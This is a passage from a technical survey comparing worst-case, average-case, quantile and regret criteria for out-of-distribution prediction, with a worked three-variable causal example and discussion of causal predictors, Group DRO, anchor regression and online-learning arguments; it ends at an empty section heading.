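# Worst-case, average-case and quantile criteria for out-of-distribution prediction

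## Domains, risks and the choice of a criterion

Out-of-distribution prediction is the task of predicting an outcome in settings that differ statistically from those where the training data were collected. Most learning theory covers the easier case, in which training and test examples come from the same source. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) illustrates the difference with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is an in-distribution problem, but translating requests from ordinary users is an out-of-distribution one, because their phrasing is more colloquial and their word frequencies differ. The usual guarantees of learning theory then no longer apply.

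Researchers usually assume that data come in groups called domains. Each domain is one setting, such as a hospital, a camera or a year, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y. Many papers call it an "environment" instead. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples. In the first, the data come from ten countries and the predictor may later be used in any other country. In the second, an economist divides a long time series into blocks of consecutive time points, and the unseen domains are future economic scenarios.

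The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores the grouping and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. With linear predictors and squared error, it is ordinary least squares. Pooling weights each domain by its number of observations, so a large hospital counts more than a small one. It also discards information about how the domains differ. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a classifier that must tell cows from camels in photographs. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. A classifier trained on the pooled pictures can do well by labelling green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The difference between 80% and 90% suggests that the background is an unstable clue, but we can see that difference only if we keep the two countries'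 data separate.

### One predictor, many risks

The risk of a predictor in a domain is its expected loss under that domain's distribution. For squared error, the risk of a predictor f is the expectation of (Y − f(X))². A fixed predictor therefore has one risk per domain, and these risks can differ widely.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, measured the spread on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. Each camera trap is a domain, and the task is to identify the animal from among 182 species. They trained on 243 traps and tested on 48 others. Their models included one trained with ERM and one trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM, which Arjovsky and Bottou's group proposed, looks for features of the input such that a single classifier built on them is optimal in every training domain at once. The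 two models had the following test risks:

| Training method | Mean | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 0.52 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 7.46 |

The ERM model's risk on its easiest trap was 0.015, about 1/350 of its risk on the hardest. Which model does better in the table depends on the criterion. ERM has the lower mean, median and maximum risk, but IRM has lower risk at the 75% and 90% quantiles. An ecologist who wants nine traps in ten to stay below some tolerable error would choose IRM, while a colleague who cares about the average would choose ERM, and more data on these 48 traps would not settle their disagreement.

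In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) formalise the difficulty for the case where one knows only a set of distributions that deployment might bring. One predictor then ranks at least as high as another only if its expected loss is no greater under every distribution in the set. This order is partial, because neither of two predictors ranks above the other when each has the lower expected loss under some distribution. In general, there is no single best predictor until somebody decides how to weigh the domains, which Singh and colleagues regard as a normative decision.

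A criterion is a rule that turns the list of risks into one number. Some criteria assume a probability distribution over domains, from which both the training domains and the future ones are drawn. For medical images, it might be a distribution over candidate hospitals, or over the changes that one hospital may make to its equipment. Each predictor then has a risk distribution, which describes how its risk varies across domains.

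Four rules for ranking predictors matter most. The average rule ranks them by their mean risk over the distribution of domains. The maximum rule, or minimax risk, ranks them by their highest risk over a stated set of domains, and it needs the set but no probabilities. The quantile rule at level alpha ranks them by the risk that each stays at or below in a share alpha of domains, so at alpha = 0.9 it ignores how high the risk is in the worst tenth. The regret rule subtracts from a predictor's risk in each domain the lowest risk that any allowed predictor could reach there, then usually ranks predictors by their largest difference. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) justify the subtraction in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* by pointing out that some domains are noisier than others, and that without it the noisiest domain alone can determine the maximum.

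### Interventions and the causal predictor

If future domains can differ arbitrarily from the training domains, no training method can offer a guarantee, so a guarantee requires assumptions about what may change. A common way to state these assumptions is with a structural causal model, in which each variable has an assignment that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention changes one or more of these assignments from outside the model, and each intervention creates a new domain. For example, moving to a new camera trap location may change the equipment, the lighting and the mix of animals.

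The causal predictor predicts the outcome Y from its direct causes alone, using the mechanism that generates Y. It is appealing because the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every domain, whatever happens to the other variables, provided that no intervention changes the assignment for Y. Bühlmann traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and adds two conditions. The change between domains must not act directly on Y, and it must not alter the mechanism that leads from X to Y. If a hospital adopts a new definition of the disease, it breaks the second condition, and there is no longer a particular reason to expect the causal predictor to be stable.

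The causal predictor leaves out the effects of Y, which often carry the most information, as symptoms do when a doctor makes a diagnosis. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a skin cancer example in which the inputs are two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. When a model moves between populations with different skin tones, one group of symptoms changes its relation to the disease, and the other may or may not. A model built on the causes alone is stable in either case. If the second group's relation to the disease stays the same, a model that adds this group is just as stable and may well predict better, but the analyst may have no way of knowing in advance that the relation will hold.

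### A three-variable example

A small model makes the trade exact. Eastwood and colleagues use it for their simulations, with one cause and one effect of the outcome:

- X1 has mean 0 and variance 1.
- Y = X1 + N, where the noise N has mean 0 and variance 2.
- X2 = Y + M, where the noise M has mean 0 and variance s.

The three sources of randomness are independent, and only s differs between domains. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X1 exposure to its cause, and X2 a laboratory reading from instruments that are precise in some hospitals and imprecise in others. The model comes from Eastwood and colleagues, but the arithmetic below is not theirs and can be checked by hand.

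Consider the predictor (1 − b)X1 + bX2, where b is the weight on the effect. Its error is Y − (1 − b)X1 − bX2. Put X1 + N in place of Y, and X1 + N + M in place of X2. The X1 terms cancel, and the error that remains is (1 − b)N − bM. Since N and M are independent with variances 2 and s, the risk is

**R(b, s) = 2(1 − b)² + b²s.**

The first term comes from the outcome's own noise, and a larger b reduces this term because X2 contains information about N. The second term comes from the noise in the reading and increases with b.

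The formula covers only weights that add up to one, and no others need to be considered. If weights a and b do not add up to one, the error contains the extra term (1 − a − b)X1, and replacing a by 1 − b removes this term and lowers the risk in every domain. In every domain, too, a weight b below 0 has higher risk than b = 0, and a weight b above 1 has higher risk than b = 1. Setting the derivative of R with respect to b to zero gives the best weight for a given domain, b = 2/(2 + s), with risk 2s/(2 + s). This weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as s goes from very small to very large values. Every b strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore the single best choice for some s, so Singh and colleagues' partial order cannot eliminate any of them.

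At b = 0 the predictor is X1 alone, which is the causal predictor. It is also an invariant-risk predictor, because its risk is 2 in every domain. At b = 2/3 the predictor is the best one for s = 1. Least squares also produces this predictor from equally sized training domains whose values of s average 1, because the risk is linear in s and the pooled risk is therefore the risk at the average s. The table also includes b = 1/3 as a compromise.

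| s | Causal, b = 0 | b = 1/3 | Least squares, b = 2/3 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.67 | 1.67 |

In a domain like the training average, the causal predictor has three times the risk of the least-squares predictor. Their risks are equal at s = 4. At s = 10 the least-squares predictor has more than twice the causal predictor's risk, and its risk keeps growing without limit, by 4/9 per unit of s. In this sense, the causal predictor is the safest choice when shifts may be arbitrarily large.

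An earlier version of the example, from Arjovsky and colleagues, holds the variance of X2's noise at 1 and lets the variances of X1 and of Y's noise change together. In a regression on both variables, the least-squares weight on X2 is 0.91 when both variances are 10 and 0.95 when both are 20. A regression on X1 alone returns the causal coefficient of 1 each time, but its risk still changes because the outcome becomes noisier. Eastwood and colleagues avoid this in the version used here by keeping the variance of Y's noise fixed.

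The four rules can give different answers in a numerical example. Suppose a predictor will serve ten equally important domains, nine with s = 1 and one with s = 10.

| Criterion | Causal, b = 0 | Least squares, b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Highest risk | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| Quantile risk at level 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Quantile risk at level 0.95 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| Highest regret | 1.33 | 3.00 |

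The average favours least squares as long as fewer than a third of the domains have s = 10. The maximum favours the causal predictor. The quantile rule favours least squares if its level is below the share of good domains, and the causal predictor if its level is above that share. Regret favours the causal predictor by a smaller margin than the maximum does, because the accuracy that predictor loses at s = 1 counts as a regret of 1.33.

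Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, describe the same trade-off for linear models in general. The causal coefficients protect against interventions of any strength on the inputs, but they predict less well on ordinary and moderately shifted data, and the paper observes that real shifts are "seldom arbitrarily large". *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) studies estimators of this kind and treats least squares and the causal coefficient as the two ends of a spectrum, where each predictor is optimal for a different class of distributions.

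In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to move along that spectrum. They take two training domains and minimize the average of the two risks plus a penalty, whose strength γ sets how far beyond the training data the predictor should hold up. In the three-variable example, with training domains at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, the penalty is (γ/2)b². The method then minimizes 2(1 − b)² + b²(1 + γ/2), which is the risk formula with s replaced by 1 + γ/2. The solution is the least-squares weight of 2/3 at γ = 0 and 1/3 at γ = 6, and it approaches the causal weight of 0 as γ grows without bound. Choosing γ therefore means choosing the value of s to prepare for. In a hospital network whose readings never get noisier than s = 4, the causal predictor does no better than the least-squares one in any hospital, but if s has no upper limit, the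 least-squares predictor's risk can grow without bound.

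## The case for guarding against the worst case

Arjovsky prefers minimax risk to an average for two practical reasons. Minimax risk requires only a set of possible domains, while an average also requires a probability for each one, and people who know something about future domains can seldom express it as a probability distribution. Even if they could, the integrals over all possible domains would often be intractable.

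Not needing probabilities matters most when there are few training domains. Records from three hospitals cannot show how often a hospital has instruments ten times as noisy as theirs, but an engineer may well know the most noise a working instrument can produce. A minimax guarantee also holds for each hospital separately. In the three-variable example, the developer of the causal predictor can tell a hospital that the predictor's risk is 2.00 before seeing any of the hospital's data. The least-squares predictor's low average risk did not help the one hospital in ten with noisy readings.

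### Why arbitrary interventions favour the causal predictor

The main theorem comes from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015). A set of inputs S is invariant if the distribution of Y given S is the same in every domain. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on Y. The proposed predictor is the expected value of Y given S. The theorem states that no continuous function of all the inputs has a lower maximum squared error than this predictor over all distributions where the distribution of Y given S stays the same, however the other inputs change.

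For any other predictor f and any domain Q in the collection, the proof constructs a second domain P in which S and Y have the same joint distribution as in Q, while the remaining inputs keep their own distribution but are independent of S and Y. P also belongs to the collection, because the relation between S and Y has not changed. In P the remaining inputs carry no information about Y, so f cannot have a lower risk there than the predictor based on S. That predictor ignores the remaining inputs, so its risk is the same in P as in Q. The risk of f in P is therefore at least as high as the S-based predictor's risk in Q. Since this holds for every Q, f cannot have a lower maximum risk than the S-based predictor.

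The proof is shorter in the three-variable example. In the risk formula 2(1 − b)² + b²s, the second term grows without limit as s increases unless b is 0, so only the causal predictor has a finite maximum risk. Arjovsky reaches the same conclusion in a variant where the effect equals βY plus noise and β can be any real number. This argument does not show how large s must be before another predictor does worse than the causal one. With b = 0.01, the risk exceeds the causal predictor's risk of 2 only when s exceeds 398, which is 398 times the noise in an average training hospital.

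The domain P in the general proof corresponds to a more ordinary failure, in which a laboratory mixes up its samples so that every reading belongs to some other patient. At s = 1 the readings still have variance 4, so each looks normal on its own, but they are now independent of the patient's own illness. If Z is the misassigned reading, the predictor with weight b has error bX1 + N − bZ and risk 2 + 5b². The least-squares predictor has risk 4.22 in this hospital, and every nonzero weight gives a risk above 2.

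### Three meanings of "worst case"

Researchers use "worst case" for the worst domain observed in training, the worst domain in a bounded set, or the worst outcome of any intervention at all. These definitions can lead to very different predictors.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) treat observed groups of training examples as domains. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), minimizes the highest loss over these groups. In one test, a network must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Group DRO also guards against any mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the highest of them.

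Group DRO did little at first, because a large neural network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost nothing to reduce in the worst one. It began to work well when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly, for instance with a heavy penalty on large weights. An ERM network with ordinary settings classified 97.3% of the test birds correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. With Group DRO and the heavy penalty, accuracy was 84.6% in the worst group and 96.6% overall. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 86.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%. These are large gains for a small loss in overall accuracy, but the test groups were the same as the training groups, and the guarantee does not extend to a new background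 such as a city street.

Arjovsky explains this limit by proving that, under mild conditions, a predictor that minimizes the highest training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. The method therefore interpolates between the training domains. In the three-variable example with training domains at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, all the weight goes to the noisier domain, and the solution is b = 0.571, close to the least-squares value of 0.667.

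A bounded set includes domains beyond those seen in training, but only up to a limit. Suppose that engineers can vouch that s never exceeds 10. The risk rises with s, so it is highest at s = 10, where it equals 2(1 − b)² + 10b². This is minimized at b = 2/12 ≈ 0.167, which gives a highest risk of 1.67.

Many researchers define the set of possible test distributions as those within a fixed statistical distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues object that such a set can include implausible distributions, which the model must then be trained to handle. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, define the set by interventions instead. A domain can then belong to the set even if it is far from the training data by any common measure of distance, as when a laboratory's instruments all read too high by a large fixed amount.

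The table compares the three sets in the three-variable example.

| Domains guarded against | Weight b | Highest risk in the set | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains, s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 | 0.571 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 3.63 | 33.02 |
| Every s from 0 to 10 | 0.167 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| Every s, without limit | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

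If the noise has an upper limit S, the minimax weight is 2/(2 + S), which is above zero for every finite S. So when hospitals differ only in how noisy their readings are, the causal predictor is minimax only if the noise has no limit.

With other kinds of shift, a single domain can be enough to make the causal predictor optimal in the worst case. Christiansen and colleagues consider models in which hidden factors influence both the inputs and Y. They prove that the causal function is a minimax solution if the set of domains contains one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the hidden factors. The mixed-up samples are such an intervention, with N as the hidden factor. A hospital network that regards one such laboratory as possible therefore does not need to agree on the largest value of s.

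*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) gives another finite example, with three domains. In one, the noise in the effect is three times as large as usual, and in another, the effect's sign is reversed. The causal predictor is not the best predictor in any of the three domains, but it is the only linear predictor that is minimax over all of them. The same argument works in the three-variable example. Suppose one hospital records Y + M and another records −Y + M, both with s = 1. For a predictor with weight a on X1 and weight b on X2, the two risks average 2 + (1 − a)² + 4b². The higher risk is at least this average, so it is at least 2. Only the causal predictor, with a = 1 and b = 0, attains 2.

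If the two hospitals are equally common, the causal predictor also has the lowest average risk. Similarly, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that if the strength of an effect varies randomly around zero, the invariant predictor's average risk on new domains is no higher than that of pooled least squares. When the strength varies around some other value, this holds only if the variation is large enough.

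### Preparing for the wrong set

A bounded set of interventions gives better predictions than an unbounded one, provided that the bound is right. Christiansen and colleagues consider an analyst who finds the minimax solution for one set of interventions and later faces another. If the later interventions all lie inside the original set, the solution's highest risk is no greater than the causal function's. If some lie outside it, the solution can do worse than the causal function. They conclude that an analyst can improve on the causal function when there is reason to believe that the future set is not much larger than the specified one.

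In the three-variable example, the analyst has a generous margin for misjudging the size of a shift. A predictor prepared for noise up to S has weight 2/(2 + S), and its risk stays below the causal predictor's risk of 2 until s = 2S + 2. For S = 10, that point is s = 22. The analyst can therefore underestimate the limit by half and still do no worse than the causal predictor.

Misjudging the kind of shift does more harm than misjudging its size. The predictor prepared for s = 10 has risk 2.14 in the hospital with mixed-up samples and 2.86 in the hospital with reversed readings, while the causal predictor has risk 2.00 in both. The least-squares predictor has risks of 4.22 and 7.78. Christiansen and colleagues' result therefore supports the causal predictor most strongly when nobody can list the ways an input might go wrong. When the kinds of failure are known and only their size is uncertain,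 it is hard to do better than a predictor prepared for shifts somewhat larger than expected.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed a method that guards against the worst case within a bounded set of shifts and is almost as easy to compute as least squares. It uses an anchor, a variable that may influence the others but is not influenced by them. The domain label can serve as the anchor, and the analyst needs it only during training.

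With a domain label as the anchor, one takes the residual, which is Y minus the prediction, and splits it into the mean residual of its domain and the deviation from that mean. Anchor regression minimizes

**(average squared deviation from the domain mean) + γ × (average squared domain mean).**

When the tuning parameter γ is 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, and the method is least squares. When γ is 0, only the variation within domains counts. As γ grows, the mean residual in every domain is pushed closer to zero. If the anchor affects Y only through the inputs and is unconnected to the hidden factors, the limit is the causal predictor.

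Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in linear models this sum equals the highest risk over a bounded set of shifts. A shift adds some amount to one or more variables, which also changes everything that depends on them. The set contains shifts in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times the size of the training shifts. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how much larger than the training shifts a future shift may be.

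In the three-variable example, the restriction on directions reduces anchor regression to least squares. The hospitals differ only in the noise of their readings, so the mean residual is zero in every hospital for every predictor. The second term therefore vanishes, and anchor regression returns the least-squares weight of 2/3 whatever the value of γ. The penalty of Berarducci and colleagues does respond to differences in noise, because it compares the domains' risks.

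Suppose instead that the two training hospitals have equally noisy instruments, with s = 1, but that one laboratory's readings are 1 unit too high and the other's 1 unit too low. The mean residuals are then −b and b, and the objective is

**2(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,**

with solution b = 2/(3 + γ). Least squares, at γ = 1, gives b = 0.5. At γ = 9 the weight is 0.167 and the predictor is minimax for readings up to 3 units too high or too low, with a highest risk of 1.67. Limiting the offset to 3 thus leads to the same predictor as limiting the noise to s = 10, since a fixed offset of 3 adds 9 to the mean squared error of the reading.

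The method's inventors use a different example, in which an unobserved factor H affects both the input and the outcome. The input is X = A + H + noise, where the anchor A is 1 or −1, and the outcome is Y = X + 2H + noise. H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal slope is 1, and least squares gives 5/3 because X also carries information about H. In a future domain, a fixed shift t takes the place of A. Substituting the equations gives a risk of (b − 1)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1 for slope b, and hence the following risks:

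| Shift t² | Least squares, slope 1.67 | Anchor regression with γ = 5, slope 1.29 | Causal, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 8.56 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5 the method is minimax for shifts up to t² = 5, and it does no worse than the causal slope until t² = 12. An intensive care unit choosing γ would be deciding how large a change in its patients to guard against. Rothenhäusler and colleagues, three of whom have done much to develop causal prediction, say that the causal parameter can be "unnecessarily conservative" as a predictor.

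They also point out that the direct causal effect's guarantee covers all interventions on the inputs, but not interventions on hidden factors or on Y. In a variation on their example, they shift the hidden factor H and leave the mechanism for X unchanged. The direct causal effect then predicts worse than least squares and worse than anchor regression with γ = 5, however large the shift. Anchor regression can protect against some interventions on hidden factors or on Y, if the anchor moved the same variables during training.

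### When some inputs are out of reach

Anchor regression limits how far variables may move. One can also limit which variables may move, which can give a better guarantee without bounding how strong the shifts are. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study a set of inputs called the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of Y and every direct effect of Y that the permitted interventions cannot change, either directly or through another effect of Y. It also contains the other direct causes of those effects. The authors prove that the predictor based on the stable blanket has no higher risk than the causal predictor in any domain that the permitted interventions can create.

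Predicting from the stable blanket can give much lower risk than the causal predictor. If the three-variable example includes a second laboratory reading, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1, and no hospital ever changes how it takes this reading, then the stable blanket consists of X1 and the new reading. The best predictor based on them has risk 0.67 in every hospital, however bad the first reading becomes. The causal predictor still has risk 2.00 because it does not use the knowledge that the new reading is safe.

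Kühne and colleagues tried this on a physical apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light source and several light sensors. An opponent could see the predictor and choose among up to 49 settings that interfered with two of the sensors. The predictor that used every input had the highest error when the opponent had many settings to choose from. A predictor that used only the light source's colour settings was stable, but under normal conditions it was less accurate than one that also used two sensors the opponent could not affect. A procedure that searched for stable and informative inputs across three training domains selected these same two sensors without using knowledge of the causal structure.

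However, the stable blanket is not always minimax among all predictors. Kühne and colleagues prove that it is when interventions can be strong enough to cut the link between Y and the inputs the blanket leaves out, and they construct an example where interventions cannot do this. Let Y be a fair coin flip and X2 an effect of Y that interventions may alter. A second effect, X1, equals Y whenever X2 is 0, and is wrong with some probability p below one half when X2 is 1. Since X1 depends on X2, the stable blanket leaves out both, and the best remaining prediction is always one half, with a squared error of 0.25. Interventions on X2 can change how often X1 is wrong, but they cannot raise that probability above p. A predictor that uses both inputs therefore has a squared error of at most p(1 − p) in every domain, or 0.09 if p is 0.1.

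Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, found a similar case, in which a predictor built on all the stable variables has a higher worst-case risk than one that discards them. They recommend estimating the worst-case risk of each candidate set of inputs by searching for the most damaging mechanism that the changeable variables could follow, then choosing the set with the lowest risk. The rule "use whatever is invariant" is a good guide to minimax prediction, but following it does not always minimize worst-case risk.

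### Objections and replies

Eastwood and colleagues make the most common complaint about minimax training, which is that it tends to produce overly conservative predictors because the worst outcomes are unlikely in practice. Whether this is so depends on the application, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues report results on both sides. They predicted the activity of yeast genes from that of other genes, using data from experiments that each deleted one gene, and tested on held-out deletions. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and pooled regression did well. In 269 others the deleted gene was correlated with the target without causing it, and pooled regression made more severe mistakes than their method, which searches for an invariant set. On School, a benchmark with much milder differences between domains, their method did about as well as pooling. Deleting a gene is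 about as drastic as an intervention can be, so the yeast result supports caution mainly where somebody will actually change an input.

A more basic objection is that nobody can solve the minimax problem over all conceivable domains, which defenders of the approach accept. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the relation between S and Y will hold in the new domain, and they concede that no amount of training data can test it. They reply that nothing worthwhile can be said about unseen domains without an assumption of this type. Average-case criteria also need one, namely that future domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. The minimax approach doesn't require a probability distribution over domains, but it still depends on a belief about which mechanisms will stay fixed.

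Even when the mechanism for Y is fixed, the training data may not determine the minimax solution. Christiansen and colleagues describe a linear model in which the scale of a hidden factor does not affect the training data. An intervention then sets the input equal to a multiple of that factor, which makes the scale matter for prediction. Models that fit the training data equally well now have different minimax slopes, so no method can find the right one from the data. For any slope other than the causal one, there are also models that fit the training data but make its worst-case risk exceed the best possible by an arbitrarily large amount. The example is therefore an argument against promising a minimax solution, though it also gives someone who has to choose a slope a reason to prefer the causal one.

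Arjovsky also discusses the noisy domain, which Freni and colleagues cited in favour of regret. Suppose that in hospital A the outcome's own noise has variance 2 and the reading's noise has variance 0.5, while in hospital B both variances are 20. For weights between 0 and 1, the risk in A, 2(1 − b)² + 0.5b², never exceeds 2, and the risk in B, 20(1 − b)² + 20b², never falls below 10. B's risk is therefore always higher, so the minimax weight is the best weight for B, 0.5. The risk in A is then 0.625, when its minimum is 0.4.

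Arjovsky mentions two remedies. One is to require that no other predictor do at least as well in every domain and better in some. This settles ties between predictors that do equally well in the noisiest domain, but it does not help here, because any move away from 0.5 that helps A hurts B. The other remedy is to subtract a baseline from each domain's risk before taking the maximum. If the baseline is the variance of Y, which is 3 in A and 21 in B, the rule maximizes the smallest amount of variance that the predictor explains in any hospital. The quiet hospital, A, then determines the solution instead of the noisy one. The weight becomes b = 0.8, which is best for A, and the risk in B rises from 10 to 13.6. If the baseline is instead the lowest reachable risk in each domain, so that the rule minimizes the largest regret, the weight is 0.56.

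## The case for the average over domains

Under minimax risk, one kind of hospital can determine the predictor for all the others, however rare that kind may be. The average-case criterion weights each kind by how often it occurs. It assumes a distribution Q over domains and chooses the predictor f with the lowest expected risk:

**minimize the mean of R(f, e), where the domain e is a random draw from Q.**

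Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott posed the problem of unseen domains in this form in 2011, using an older two-stage model that draws a domain from Q and then examples from that domain. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem more fully and describes the application behind it. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can look for leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells, usually by drawing boundaries on scatter plots by hand. Each patient is a domain, because the distribution of cells varies between patients. A laboratory may process samples from dozens of patients a day, and it keeps the hand-sorted data from earlier ones. A distribution over domains is plausible here because next month's patients will come to the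 laboratory in much the same way as last month's did.

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, make the same assumption. They look for a transformation of the inputs that makes the domains more similar but keeps the information about Y. They show that reducing the differences between domains improves expected performance on new ones, so invariance is also useful when only the average matters.

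### When pooled training estimates the average

ERM minimizes an average over training examples, but the criterion is an average over domains. The two agree if there are many training domains, they are drawn independently from Q, and a domain's size is unrelated to its risk. Suppose one training hospital has s = 1 and 900 patients, and another has s = 10 and 100 patients. Pooling gives an average s of 1.9 and a weight of 0.513 on the reading. If both kinds of hospital are equally common, the right average is 5.5 and the right weight is 0.267. The pooled predictor's mean risk over hospitals is then 1.92, compared with 1.47 for the right weight. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this error by averaging the loss within each domain first and then across domains.

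To minimize the average risk in the three-variable example, we need a distribution for s. Let the logarithm of s be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the hospitals then have s below 1, but a few have very noisy readings, which raise the mean of s to 1.65. Since the risk is linear in s, the mean risk of any predictor equals its risk at s = 1.65. The best weight is therefore 2/(2 + 1.65) = 0.548, with a mean risk of 0.90.

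| Predictor | Weight b | Mean risk | Share of hospitals where it does worse than the causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 2.00 | – |
| Minimax for s up to 10 | 0.167 | 1.43 | 0.1% |
| Best on average | 0.548 | 0.90 | 4.8% |
| Least squares for an average s of 1 | 0.667 | 0.95 | 8.3% |

The predictor that is best on average has less than half the causal predictor's mean risk, and it does worse than the causal predictor only where s exceeds 5.3, in about one hospital in twenty. It is also fairly insensitive to mistakes about Q. An analyst with only a few training hospitals could easily estimate the mean of s as 1 or 3 instead of 1.65, but the resulting predictors have mean risks of 0.95 and 0.98. This is because the solution depends on Q only through the mean of s. Two hospital networks with the same mean therefore get the same predictor, even if the worst hospitals in one are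 far worse than in the other.

Pooled ERM is no longer the best method when unlabelled inputs from the new domain are available before prediction. Blanchard and colleagues let the predictor depend on the distribution of these inputs as well as on the individual case. In the example, the variance of the readings is 3 + s, so the predictor can work out s from a batch of readings from a new hospital and use the best weight for that hospital. This lowers the mean risk from 0.90 to 0.72. They prove that such a predictor can reach the lowest possible risk in almost every domain if the distribution of the inputs determines how Y depends on them. Their method did better than pooling on synthetic data and in three real applications.

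### A repeated game

The average-case criterion needs a distribution over domains, and its critics doubt that anyone can know it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, defend average performance without assuming such a distribution. They object that minimax training treats each new domain as the choice of an opponent who knows the predictor, although "in reality, distribution shift is rarely adversarial". Suppose a developer uses the minimax predictor and keeps meeting the same domain, which is milder than the worst case. That domain is more likely to be typical than to have been chosen by an opponent to maximize loss, so the developer should switch to the predictor that is best for it.

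Rosenfeld and colleagues turn this into a game with many rounds. In each round, the player chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses a mixture of a fixed set of domains, and the player suffers the predictor's risk on that mixture. The player then sees the mixture and may revise the predictor. After T rounds the player's cumulative regret is

**(total risk suffered) − (total risk of the best single predictor in hindsight).**

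Regret here compares the player with one fixed predictor for the whole sequence, whereas regret within a single domain compares with the best predictor for that domain. If the fixed predictor's risk were not subtracted, an adversarial game would only repeat the minimax problem in every round. Because it is subtracted, the player can do badly in some rounds as long as the regret per round shrinks. If the domains are random draws from some Q and the regret per round shrinks to zero, the player's average risk approaches that of the predictor with the lowest expected risk under Q. If the sequence is instead so adversarial that an invariant predictor is best in hindsight, the player does as well as that predictor in the long run.

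For mixtures of the given domains, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to log T. A simple strategy called follow-the-leader achieves this rate by choosing, in each round, the predictor with the lowest total risk over all the domains so far, as ERM does. Suppose a developer encounters one hospital with s = 10 and then nine with s = 1. ERM now uses a weight of 0.513 and has risk 0.74 in the next hospital with s = 1, while the weight prepared for s = 10 has risk 1.42 there.

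A harder version of the game lets the adversary extrapolate beyond the given domains. The mixture weights must still add up to one, but each may be as low as −α. With domains at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, the adversary can reach s = 1.5 + α and s = 0.5 − α, the second of which is an impossible negative variance for large α. If the adversary can respond to the player's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round shrinks to zero. Such a guarantee is possible if the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, but it is NP-hard to achieve, and regret grows at least in proportion to √T. A noisy variant of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total risk before minimizing it, attains this rate given a solver for the hard optimization problem.

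These results make ERM minimax-optimal only in the rate at which cumulative regret grows, and other algorithms may share that rate. The theorems also require a strongly convex loss, which holds for squared error in the three-variable example but not for the training loss of a neural network. The player must be able to retrain after every round, but a hospital may use a finished product for years without retraining it. Most importantly, every new domain must be a reweighting of the same few domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt this assumption. Because ERM often fails in practice, they take its optimality in the game as a sign that reweighting is a poor model of how new domains arise. The argument is most convincing when developers update a system often and can tolerate individual errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept the single-round minimax problem for applications in which even a small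 mistake could be fatal.

### Random, dense shifts

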